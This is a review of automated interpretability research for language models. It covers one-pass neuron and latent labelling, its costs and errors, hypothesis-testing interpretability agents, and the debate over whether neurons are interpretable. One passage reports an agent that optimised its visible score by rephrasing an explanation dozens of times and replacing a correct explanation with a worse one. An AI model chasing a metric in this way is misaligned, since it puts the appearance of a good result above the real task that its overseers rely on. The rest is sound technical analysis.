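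Scoring dozens of descriptions per neuron with a large judge would have been too slow, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the simulation. They also trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best of 50 descriptions it had written for each of 2,000 neurons. It then wrote 25 descriptions for every pole in the model. The average best score follows a power law in the number of descriptions, with each extra one helping less. The untrained explainer would have needed about 150 descriptions to match the best of 50 from the trained one.

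To compare these labels with human ones, the team had four experts each describe several neurons. The expert with the consistently highest scores, one of the paper's authors, then described 100 more. This expert saw the same passages as the explainer and could revise a description after seeing its score. On held-out passages, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

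The comparison was uneven because the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert made about three. The judge may also have favoured the explainer, since it was trained on descriptions from a similar one. With an ordinary Llama model as the judge, the averages fell to 0.38 for the explainer and 0.34 for the expert, and the automated description won for 65 neurons. This gap is smaller but still unlikely to be due to chance. Even 0.38 is well above the average of 0.151 that Choi and colleagues cite for OpenAI's explanations, though the two projects differed in subject model, text and much else.

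A bigger problem is that an overly broad description would rarely lose marks, because the judge saw 20 of a neuron's strongest passages and only five random ones. People who wrote explanations for the website Neuronpedia, which used language models to score them, ran into this problem. One commented "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another complained that the top-scoring explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing". Choi and colleagues add that a trained judge may pick up links between wording and activations that no human reader would see, and so give higher scores to descriptions that people find less clear.

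The score isn't arbitrary, because neurons that were hard for the expert were also hard for the explainer, and OpenAI had found that people preferred explanations with higher simulation scores. The result is good evidence that a machine can match a person who reads the same passages and spends 3.6 minutes on each neuron, as the expert did. It is much weaker evidence about what a person could learn with an hour and the freedom to try new text, because the experiment counted only knowledge that raises the score.

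### What a label costs

EleutherAI brought the cost down further with an open-source pipeline, now called Delphi. In July 2024 it estimated the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2:

| Method | Total | Per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

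Nearly all of the saving comes from cheaper tests. With Claude, writing explanations for a million features would cost $3,400. Scoring them would cost $96,000 by simulation, but $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. However, these prices assume only five test passages per feature, so a label that costs a tenth of a cent has had very little testing. EleutherAI used 70 passages per feature in its own experiments, and at that rate detection with Claude would cost about $35,600 per million features. The cost of simulation would rise in the same proportion, so the pipeline would still be cheaper.

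Transluce spent about $21,100 on its database, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Each neuron got 50 descriptions, 25 for each pole, so generating and testing one description cost about 0.09 cents, the same as EleutherAI's cheapest option.

### Where the labels go

Neuronpedia is the main public site for such labels. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, built on OpenAI's data and code. When the site added SAE latents, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote their automatic labels, which *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* called "not currently amazing". In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced that it had data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other directions by the text of their explanations, or enter a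 passage to see which ones fire on it. They can also steer a model with the units they find. Programs can do all of this without the website.

Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), for example, used the labels to look for neurons that could detect harmful text or steer a model's behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked candidates using the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, its automated description and a readout of the words it promotes. The team then tested the chosen neurons on the actual task. A wrong label does limited harm here, because the neuron will fail the test. An incomplete label is more of a problem, because the search may never pick the neuron.

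Some newer work avoids labelling units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the subject model. They train one copy to describe the model's internal activity at some point in a text, and the other to rebuild that activity from the description alone. The description then serves as an explanation of what the model represents at that point. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read.

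### Typical errors

Labels written only from the strongest passages tend to be too narrow. EleutherAI compared explanations based on a latent's top 10, 20 or 40 passages with explanations based on passages from its whole range of activations. Those based on the whole range scored better, mainly because they were also accurate for weaker activations. This is easy to fix, but Transluce's database, like OpenAI's, used only top passages. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with a large influence on a particular answer were sometimes far less active than they were in the passages used to describe them. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. Neuronpedia lets visitors test latents on their own text because "maximum activating examples can be misleading" (*Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*).

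Labels can also blur several uses of a unit into one vague phrase. The explainer has to write a label even when the passages have little in common, so it may produce something like "terms related to technical information", which fits almost anything. Using one label for a neuron's positive and negative activations can cause the same problem. One of Transluce's neurons has its strongest positive activations on passages about the east coast of the United States or the eastern Sierra, and its strongest negative ones on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. A single label for both would probably be something like "American places", which hides the contrast between east and west.

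Asking the explainer to reason step by step doesn't seem to help. EleutherAI found that it made explanations vaguer, because the explainer focused on irrelevant details, and Choi and colleagues found that it lowered scores. Scoring doesn't reliably filter out vague labels either, as Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. Some neurons may also do something too complicated to describe in a short phrase, or represent a concept that people have no word for, and a better explainer would not solve that.

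The remaining error is to ignore what the unit causes. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and the passages that activate it would look the same either way. EleutherAI found a latent in the language model Pythia that fired on punctuation and small words such as prepositions. The explainer found no pattern in these tokens, and could label the latent only when it was also given a list of the tokens the latent promotes, which were "her", "she" and similar words.

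Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description covers when the neuron activates and does not mention John, so anyone who searched the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron.

One-pass labelling can also start from a neuron's effect on the model's output. *Neuron Persona Library*, a public database from 2026, covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. It records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron's activation was forced up and then down, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled each reply. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it said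 it was a smallpox virus. These labels don't describe when a neuron fires in normal use. They also depend on a single question and on very strong pushes. Under those pushes, about a third of replies changed when the same prompts were processed in different batches. The clearest personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in a rerun with three different batch layouts.

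## Agents that form hypotheses and run experiments

An interpretability agent can test an explanation by writing new text and checking whether the unit fires on it, which a one-pass explainer cannot do. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that this produces better explanations. But in one comparison, an agent with a full set of tools did no better than one-pass labelling, and human experts scored below both.

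### The loop, followed through one latent

Most of these agents work in roughly the same way:

1. The agent reads the passages on which the unit fires most strongly, and sometimes a list of the words the unit promotes.
2. It proposes several rival explanations.
3. It writes new texts on which the rivals predict different activations, such as near-misses that one explanation covers and another excludes.
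4. A program runs the subject model on these texts and returns the unit's activations.
5. The agent drops, narrows or widens its explanations to fit the results, and goes back to step 3.
6. It stops when the leading explanation survives new tests or the budget runs out.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, give a worked case from an SAE for Gemma-2. The latent fires on informal French. Its one-pass label mentioned knowledge and understanding, technology and troubleshooting, but left out the language. To test a label, their agent writes 12 texts that fit it and 12 matched controls that do not, and then compares the activations:

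effect size = (average on fitting texts − average on controls) / pooled standard deviation

An effect size above 0.8 counts as large. The agent also runs a small detection test, with five firing and five silent passages.

| Explanation | Effect size | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Revision 1: French colloquial expressions in informal talk about technology | 2.24 | 1.00 |
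| Revision 2: informal French phrases, particularly about technology | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| Revision 3: informal French phrases, with a focus on technology | −0.72 | 1.00 |
| Revision 4: informal French expressions, with a focus on technology | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The first revision produced nearly all of the improvement. Texts written from the original label activated the latent no more than the controls did, and adding the word "French" to the label raised their activation above the controls. The later revisions mostly reword the explanation, yet two explanations that mean almost the same thing have very different effect sizes, one 2.53 and the other below zero. Twelve texts on each side are evidently too few for a stable measurement. All four revisions also keep the reference to technology, and testing a few French sentences about cooking would have shown whether that reference is necessary.

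The agent chose revision 2 by ranking the explanations on seven measures and averaging the ranks. One of the seven, a version of fuzzing, is doubtful because its score rises when the judge accepts tokens that the program marked at random, and accepting such a token is usually a mistake. Without that measure, revisions 1 and 2 would have roughly tied.

The loop ends when the same explanation stays top-ranked, its average rank has stopped improving by more than half a place, and new controls produce no more counterexamples. Sometimes explanations with quite different meanings all score well, as with a latent that seemed to respond both to code and equations and to medical research terms. The agent then flags the unit as polysemantic and reports all of these explanations.

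### Origins at MIT

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell how well an agent explains one. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore built more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew, and asked language models to work out what each one did. Some functions did arithmetic or rearranged letters. Others imitated parts of a language model, for instance by detecting a concept such as winter sports, or by returning the capital of any country outside Asia. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately.

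The team also compared how GPT-4 did when it worked from ten fixed examples, when it chose all its own inputs, and when it started with the examples and then ran experiments. A judge read each description and picked which of three cases matched it, so guessing would score 0.33.

| Type of function | Fixed examples | Own experiments | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detectors | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
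| Factual relations | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Without examples, the agent tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to spiders. With examples, it did no better on concepts than an explainer that ran no experiments. Experiments helped with relations, some of which had exceptions that could easily be absent from a handful of examples.

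The same group then built MAIA, an agent for studying image models (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It could look up the 15 images that activated a unit most, generate new images, and edit existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. To limit confirmation bias, it could also have a separate copy of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier experiments. The team tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models. Its descriptions predicted activations on new images better than one-pass descriptions did, and often about as well as those of human experts with the same tools. But the team found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples.

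MAIA was also expensive and not very reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with a newer model on 100 neurons from each of two image models, which cost about $65 for one and $116 for the other. The first run produced no description for roughly 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other. Researchers still use MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) has it label visual concepts in at most 25 rounds per concept.

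### How much refinement improves a label

The largest reported gains for language models come from *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a latent, writes texts to test them, reads the resulting activations and decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. The team tested this method on 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in each of three subject models, and compared the results with explanations GPT-5 wrote in one pass from the same kind of passages.

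One of these latents, in the small language model Qwen3-4B, had a one-pass label about English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but the latent did not activate. It did activate on "can't". Another latent, in Gemma-2-2B, activates on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The agent wrote "He turned the lock on the door" to check whether the latent also activates on ordinary locks, and it did not.

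Han and colleagues used two tests, input synthesis and simulation. In input synthesis, a new text counted as a success if it activated the latent at least half as strongly as the original passage that activated it most. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate rose from 0.30 for one-pass explanations to 0.59 for the agent's. The average simulation score rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

Input synthesis favors this agent for two reasons. The loop keeps explanations whose test texts make the latent fire, which is almost exactly what input synthesis measures. Input synthesis also doesn't penalize explanations that are too narrow, and many of the agent's explanations essentially describe one word or word fragment, such as "terrestrial". The simulation passages included weak and medium activations, so the agent's small gain on simulation is some evidence that it did not just trade recall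 for precision.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* focuses on SAE latents that are hard to interpret. Its agents also form hypotheses, test them on new text and revise them, and they achieved 7.7 percent greater prediction accuracy than existing automated methods. They explained some latents that had baffled the researchers, including one that fires on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. The paper argues that many supposedly uninterpretable latents may just need more than one attempt to explain. The example is encouraging, but an average gain on hard cases needs careful interpretation because scores for single latents are noisy. If researchers pick latents because they scored badly, some will score better the next time even if the explainer is no better.

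Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, a revised explanation ranked above the original one-pass label for 83 percent of 60 latents. The same was true for 79 percent of 300 latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 percent of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

The Claude and Gemini results are weak evidence of any improvement, because up to four revisions compete with one original. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. The chance figure is lower if the revisions are close copies of one another, since they then tend to rank above or below the original together, but even for identical revisions it would be 50 percent. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first far more often than any single revision did.

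*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that one label may have to cover several unrelated uses of a neuron. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the passages that activate the neuron most. It then splits these into single conditions, and a program groups the conditions with similar meanings. GPT-4o rewrites one explanation per group for up to five rounds, with eight candidates in each, and a program keeps the candidate that best predicts the neuron's activations.

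The team applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and found about five uses per neuron in Llama and a little over two in the other models. The rewriting stage raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

However, the version with the rewriting stage gets up to 40 extra attempts at each explanation. Choi and colleagues had already raised scores by writing many descriptions and keeping the best, with no feedback between attempts, so extra attempts alone might explain the gain. Liu and colleagues also choose among candidates by their scores on held-out passages, and they don't mention using separate passages for the final scores. If they used the same passages for both, part of the gain comes from picking candidates that happened to score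 well on them.

The splitting doesn't always help the reader either. One Llama neuron fires on American towns such as Corvallis, Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater. The earlier method gives a single description of this, with the added detail that a university or state name often appears nearby. NeuronScope replaces it with three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The third covers the other two and is probably far too broad. The number of uses per neuron therefore partly counts overlapping descriptions of the same thing.

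### Finding the unit before explaining it

All of this assumes that someone has already chosen a unit. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles Spanish, or how it responds to requests for dangerous information, first has to find the relevant units among many thousands.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a second loop that searches for latents to explain. The user supplies prompts in groups, such as prompts in different languages. A program records every latent's activation on every prompt and tests whether it is higher in one group than in the rest, correcting for the large number of tests. An AI judge then screens the latents that show a clear difference. It kept only 6 of 3,394 candidates for the Semitic languages and 30 of 753 for the Germanic languages. The latents it keeps can go to the explanation loop, whose results can lead to a new search.

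The method also works on neurons. Researchers had trained a small model of Python code to have very few connections, and had found four important neurons in it by hand, which took about a day. The program found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one of the others because it searches for differences between groups of prompts. One group had single quotation marks and the other had double, and that neuron fires on both.

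Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested how well general-purpose agents do at such searches. Ten agents each received 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the best latent for each among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They could write as many test texts as they liked. The team scored their choices against reference latents from Neuronpedia:

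| Measure | Reference latents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the concept and not on near-misses or unrelated text | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Ranks high among all latents on texts about the concept | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Steers the model towards the concept | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

The agents designed some good experiments. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent about cats and found one that fired at 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", on which the latent fired at 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", on which it fired at 24.5. The latent was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus rejected it and found a better one.

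They were worse at acting on the results. When searching for a Portuguese latent, the same model wrote a Portuguese sentence and its English translation, then submitted a latent that had scored higher on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a latent about clinical symptoms, chose one that fired at 70.3 on a medical history without symptoms, and dismissed the reading as negligible. Agents that analyse circuits have a similar weakness. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that the evidence usually supported stronger models' first hypotheses, and that most failures came later, when the agents tried to validate those hypotheses.

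### An agent that only matched one-pass labels

In a study posted on the online forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne began by examining the mistakes of Delphi, EleutherAI's one-pass pipeline. They read its explanations of 50 latents in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the latent was about the next word, two were simply wrong, and three were hard to read.

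They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, tools aimed at each kind of mistake. The agent could fetch passages from the whole range of activations, list the words a latent promotes, and steer the model. It could write texts that should make the latent fire, texts that should not, matched pairs, and texts designed to break its current explanation. It could also score an explanation at any time and save notes. Running the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent.

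For comparison, human interpretability experts wrote their own explanations using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the judging. The embedding score in the table comes from comparing the explanation's meaning with that of the passages.

| Explanations of 27 latents | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
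| Delphi, one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent had several problems. On one latent, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row to gain 2 percent. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used steering, because nothing it learned that way raised its score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

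They suspect the scores have a ceiling because most of a latent's activations are much weaker and messier than the top ones, so there may be no short, clean explanation for any method to find. They offer the human experts' poor results as weak evidence.

The idea that all three methods were near a ceiling doesn't fit the results very well. The experts scored 14 points lower than the agent, and a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. The individual cases suggest that the judge was the problem. For one latent, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 percent, even though any passage that fits the first explanation also fits the second. Unless the passages that didn't activate the latent often contained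 phrases like "to date", most of the drop must have come from the judge misapplying a longer and more technical sentence.

### Why the studies disagree

Agents may add little, but the LessWrong study is too small to establish that. It tested 27 latents, used a small model as the agent, and found a gap of only two points on scores that vary a lot from one draw of passages to the next. In FIND, experiments raised the success rate on factual relations, where the researchers knew the right answers, from 0.74 to 0.92. They brought no gain on concept detectors, which are closer to what most people want from a label. The 2026 papers don't settle the matter either, since they mostly compare an agent that makes many attempts with an explainer that makes one.

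A better explanation of the conflict is that the usual scores don't measure what agents do well. An agent's main advantage is finding where a unit stops firing, which detection with random silent passages hardly tests. In the French case, a label that left out the language still had a detection F1 of 0.89, although texts written from it did not activate the latent. This weakness in the scores would also explain why the agent in *SAGE* nearly doubled the success rate on input synthesis but gained only 0.07 on simulation. An agent that can see its score will also learn to write whatever raises it, as the one in the LessWrong study did.

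This explains how a real improvement could go unnoticed, but it doesn't prove there was one. Parkhamchuk and Payne thought the agent's explanations, when correct, were better for human readers, and that the human explanations were better still. They used criteria they had written themselves and don't describe a blind comparison.

The idea that agents help only with hard or polysemantic units has the least support. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* does report a gain on difficult latents. But in the LessWrong study, the agent scored 74.2 percent to Delphi's 76.2 on the five latents with the most scattered activations, and led only on the five where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation. Five latents are too few to prove much, and these scores have the same blind spot. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also found that when the original label remained the best, it was usually because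 the latent was polysemantic or poorly defined and no explanation did well. The clearest successes are on easy units, such as a latent that fires on "can't". Its one-pass label was wrong because nobody had tried "won't", and one experiment corrected it.

If that is right, a fair comparison would give both methods the same budget and score them on near-misses and on firings that the explanation fails to cover, using passages neither had seen. For the price of one agent run in the LessWrong study, EleutherAI's cheapest pipeline could write and score between 400 and 1,900 labels, so the agent should be compared with the best of several hundred one-pass explanations.

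## Agent audits of neurons in language models, and the dispute over them

The comparison between agents and one-pass labelling assumes that each unit has an explanation to find. Many interpretability researchers had stopped believing this about neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that these researchers gave up too early and that people can now understand most neurons in modern language models. If so, researchers could run agents on the neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to untangle them.

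Cammarata had helped build the case for the opposite view, and calls the new one a working hypothesis. In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which the team tested neuron descriptions written by research agents.

### The old evidence from image models

The cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 was the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's article on the essay. This explanation needs to pass the usual tests. The neuron should also fire on V shapes in other objects, and it should not fire on cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. Without such tests the explanation is weakly supported, because almost any two kinds of picture have some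 shape in common.

Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the same model in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a case of superposition, with the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons that later neurons could read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there. This was the only circuit of its kind that the two published, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

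The most informative evidence comes from retraining the model. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version would have separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were at work, the small versions should instead have had the most jumbled neurons, because they had the fewest neurons.

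That is a good reason to doubt the old account of Inception v1, but a weaker one to doubt superposition in language models, which have to represent far more kinds of things than an image classifier does.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also fired on "diy", and eventually fired on the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each new use followed from the previous one, though the neuron might look polysemantic to someone who saw it only after training.

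Under recursive generalization, a neuron's known uses help researchers decide where to look for more. In superposition, unrelated properties instead share a neuron, so a researcher who knows one use can infer almost nothing about the others.

The idea is hard to test by looking at neurons after training, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two topics. Watching neurons develop during training gives better evidence, and Cammarata reports that the pattern has held in every case so far. Even the least legible neurons in a retrained copy of the original Inception v1 came to respond to things related to what they already responded to. A blind test would be more convincing. A judge could look at pairs of uses, some from one neuron and some from two different neurons, and say which pairs come from the same neuron. If networks combine properties arbitrarily, the judge should do no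 better than chance.

Even if recursive generalization is right, it doesn't make a neuron easy to label. The label "the letters 'iy'" would fit the neuron's first use but wouldn't cover its activations on "do it yourself". An explainer would have to find the later uses that developed from the first, and a one-pass explainer can find only those that happen to be in its sample.

### The preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B

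The numbers that drew most attention come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates how many jobs each neuron pole has:

| Neuron poles | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | roughly 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% |

Earlier projects reported much lower scores. In 2023, Anthropic researchers had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress because the projects differed in subject model, tools and criteria. The earlier figures depended on whether someone could explain a neuron with the methods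 of the time, while the 90 percent figure depends on how many jobs an auditor counts.

That count depends on several choices. The first row of the table allows related offshoots, so the "do it yourself" neuron would presumably belong there, though a stricter auditor might count three jobs. Cammarata mentions a similar problem with closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one thing or two.

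The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. Another fires strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things and rarely makes a neuron illegible.

Mistakes can also make neurons look messier than they are. A tool that looked only at the preceding text recorded unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, when in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Errors like this would make 90 percent an underestimate. Counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons in the sets that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. This doesn't confirm the 90 percent figure, because the samples were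 small and a neuron that isn't an arbitrary mixture may still not have one main job.

Cammarata gave the estimate of 2 to 4 percent mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a number, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication, which seems right. Even if it is accurate, 2,000 to 4,000 of every 100,000 poles would remain unexplained. A pole with one main function also has no verified explanation until someone writes one and tests it on new text.

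### What the companion paper tested

Tigges and colleagues ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each layer has many small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The neurons in this model are gated. Each one computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, a gate g and a second sum u, and combines them:

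activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves a large positive gate almost unchanged and maps any negative gate to a number between about −0.28 and 0. With g = 4, the activation is about 11.8 when u = 3 and about −11.8 when u = −3. With g = −4 and u = −3, it is only about 0.2. Strong activations of either sign therefore usually need a positive gate, and the sign of u determines which pole is active. The two poles can respond to quite different text because u can be positive in some contexts and negative in others.

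The team described three ways neurons could have proved useless as units of explanation. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, each neuron might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires.

**Removing the weak activations.** On each pass through the model, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, that rise would lower the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 13.5 percent to about 12.8 percent.

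This shows that, on average, the model can predict text nearly as well with only its strongest expert activations. It doesn't show that anyone can interpret those activations, or that the model could do without 92.2 percent of its neurons, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next. Average loss can also change little even when a rare skill is damaged. The team's analysis of pruning includes a step that restores reasoning with "double-negative" activations. If these are the small positive values that result when g and u are both negative, some weak activations matter more to reasoning than the change in loss suggests.

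**Counting each neuron's functions.** A model can use a neuron in the same way on two passages that look unrelated to a person. Tigges and colleagues therefore grouped each neuron's firings by computational function. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and clustered the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare additional mode for tornadoes.

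This is better than asking a reader whether two passages are about the same thing, because it relies on what happens inside the model. But the number of modes depends on the tracing method and on how similar two firings must be to count as one cluster. A neuron with one dominant mode may also still have more than one meaning, and the paper states that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language. A judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

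The descriptions clearly carry information. But random text contains few near-misses, so a description that is much too broad can do equally well, as the "stop" example showed. For a neuron that rarely fires, most positive predictions could still be wrong in ordinary text. The figure is evidence that a description roughly fits the neuron, but it doesn't establish whether the description states the neuron's limits correctly.

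**Replacing the neuron with its description.** A more demanding test used the descriptions to simulate neurons. The judge predicted a neuron's activation at each token, the team put these predictions in place of the real activations, and then they measured how much of the damage from switching the neuron off had been undone:

share recovered = damage undone by the simulation / most damage that could be undone

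Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73 percent for the range in which neurons fire strongly. This is a percentage of the damage that could be undone, which can be less than the total damage. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be undone, a simulation that undid 5.84 units would score 73 percent but repair only 58 percent of the total.

This result is stronger evidence than a high correlation, because an error lowers the score only to the extent that it affects the model's predictions. The test resembles OpenAI's ablation scoring, but the simulation supplies only a number for each token. The neuron's own output vector, which the team did not have to describe, determines how that number affects the model. So the test verifies only when and how strongly a neuron fires, and would give the same result if the description were completely wrong about what the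 neuron does to the model's output.

A model used the descriptions of neurons to write passages that made those neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised accidental features of the passages that activate each neuron most, so the result is evidence against the common worry that such descriptions fit the dataset and not the neuron. The test doesn't show whether a description leaves out some of a neuron's uses. For example, a description of the Colorado neuron that omitted tornadoes could still produce a record-breaking passage about Colorado. A passage might also set a record by repeating a trigger many times, even if it resembled nothing that people write.

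All of these results are strongest for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in about 6 percent of their activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They also found that they can describe stronger activations more precisely. This partly answers the old complaint that descriptions fail on weak activations, because those activations mostly matter less in this model. It doesn't settle whether agents were needed, because none of these results compares the agents' descriptions with the best of many one-pass labels for the same neurons.

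### Larger models use more neurons at once

The pruning result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within it.

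In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
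| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether a model counts as sparse therefore depends on whether the reader cares about the share or the number. The number matters more for explaining everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token. Even if 97 percent of the descriptions of those 286,000 neurons were correct, about 8,600 would be wrong.

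The exact counts depend on the method, which keeps the neurons with the strongest activations. Another way of choosing neurons might need fewer. The budget is also a percentage of each model's own loss. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9 percent allows a smaller absolute increase in loss. That probably accounts for some of the rise in the counts, but it seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference.

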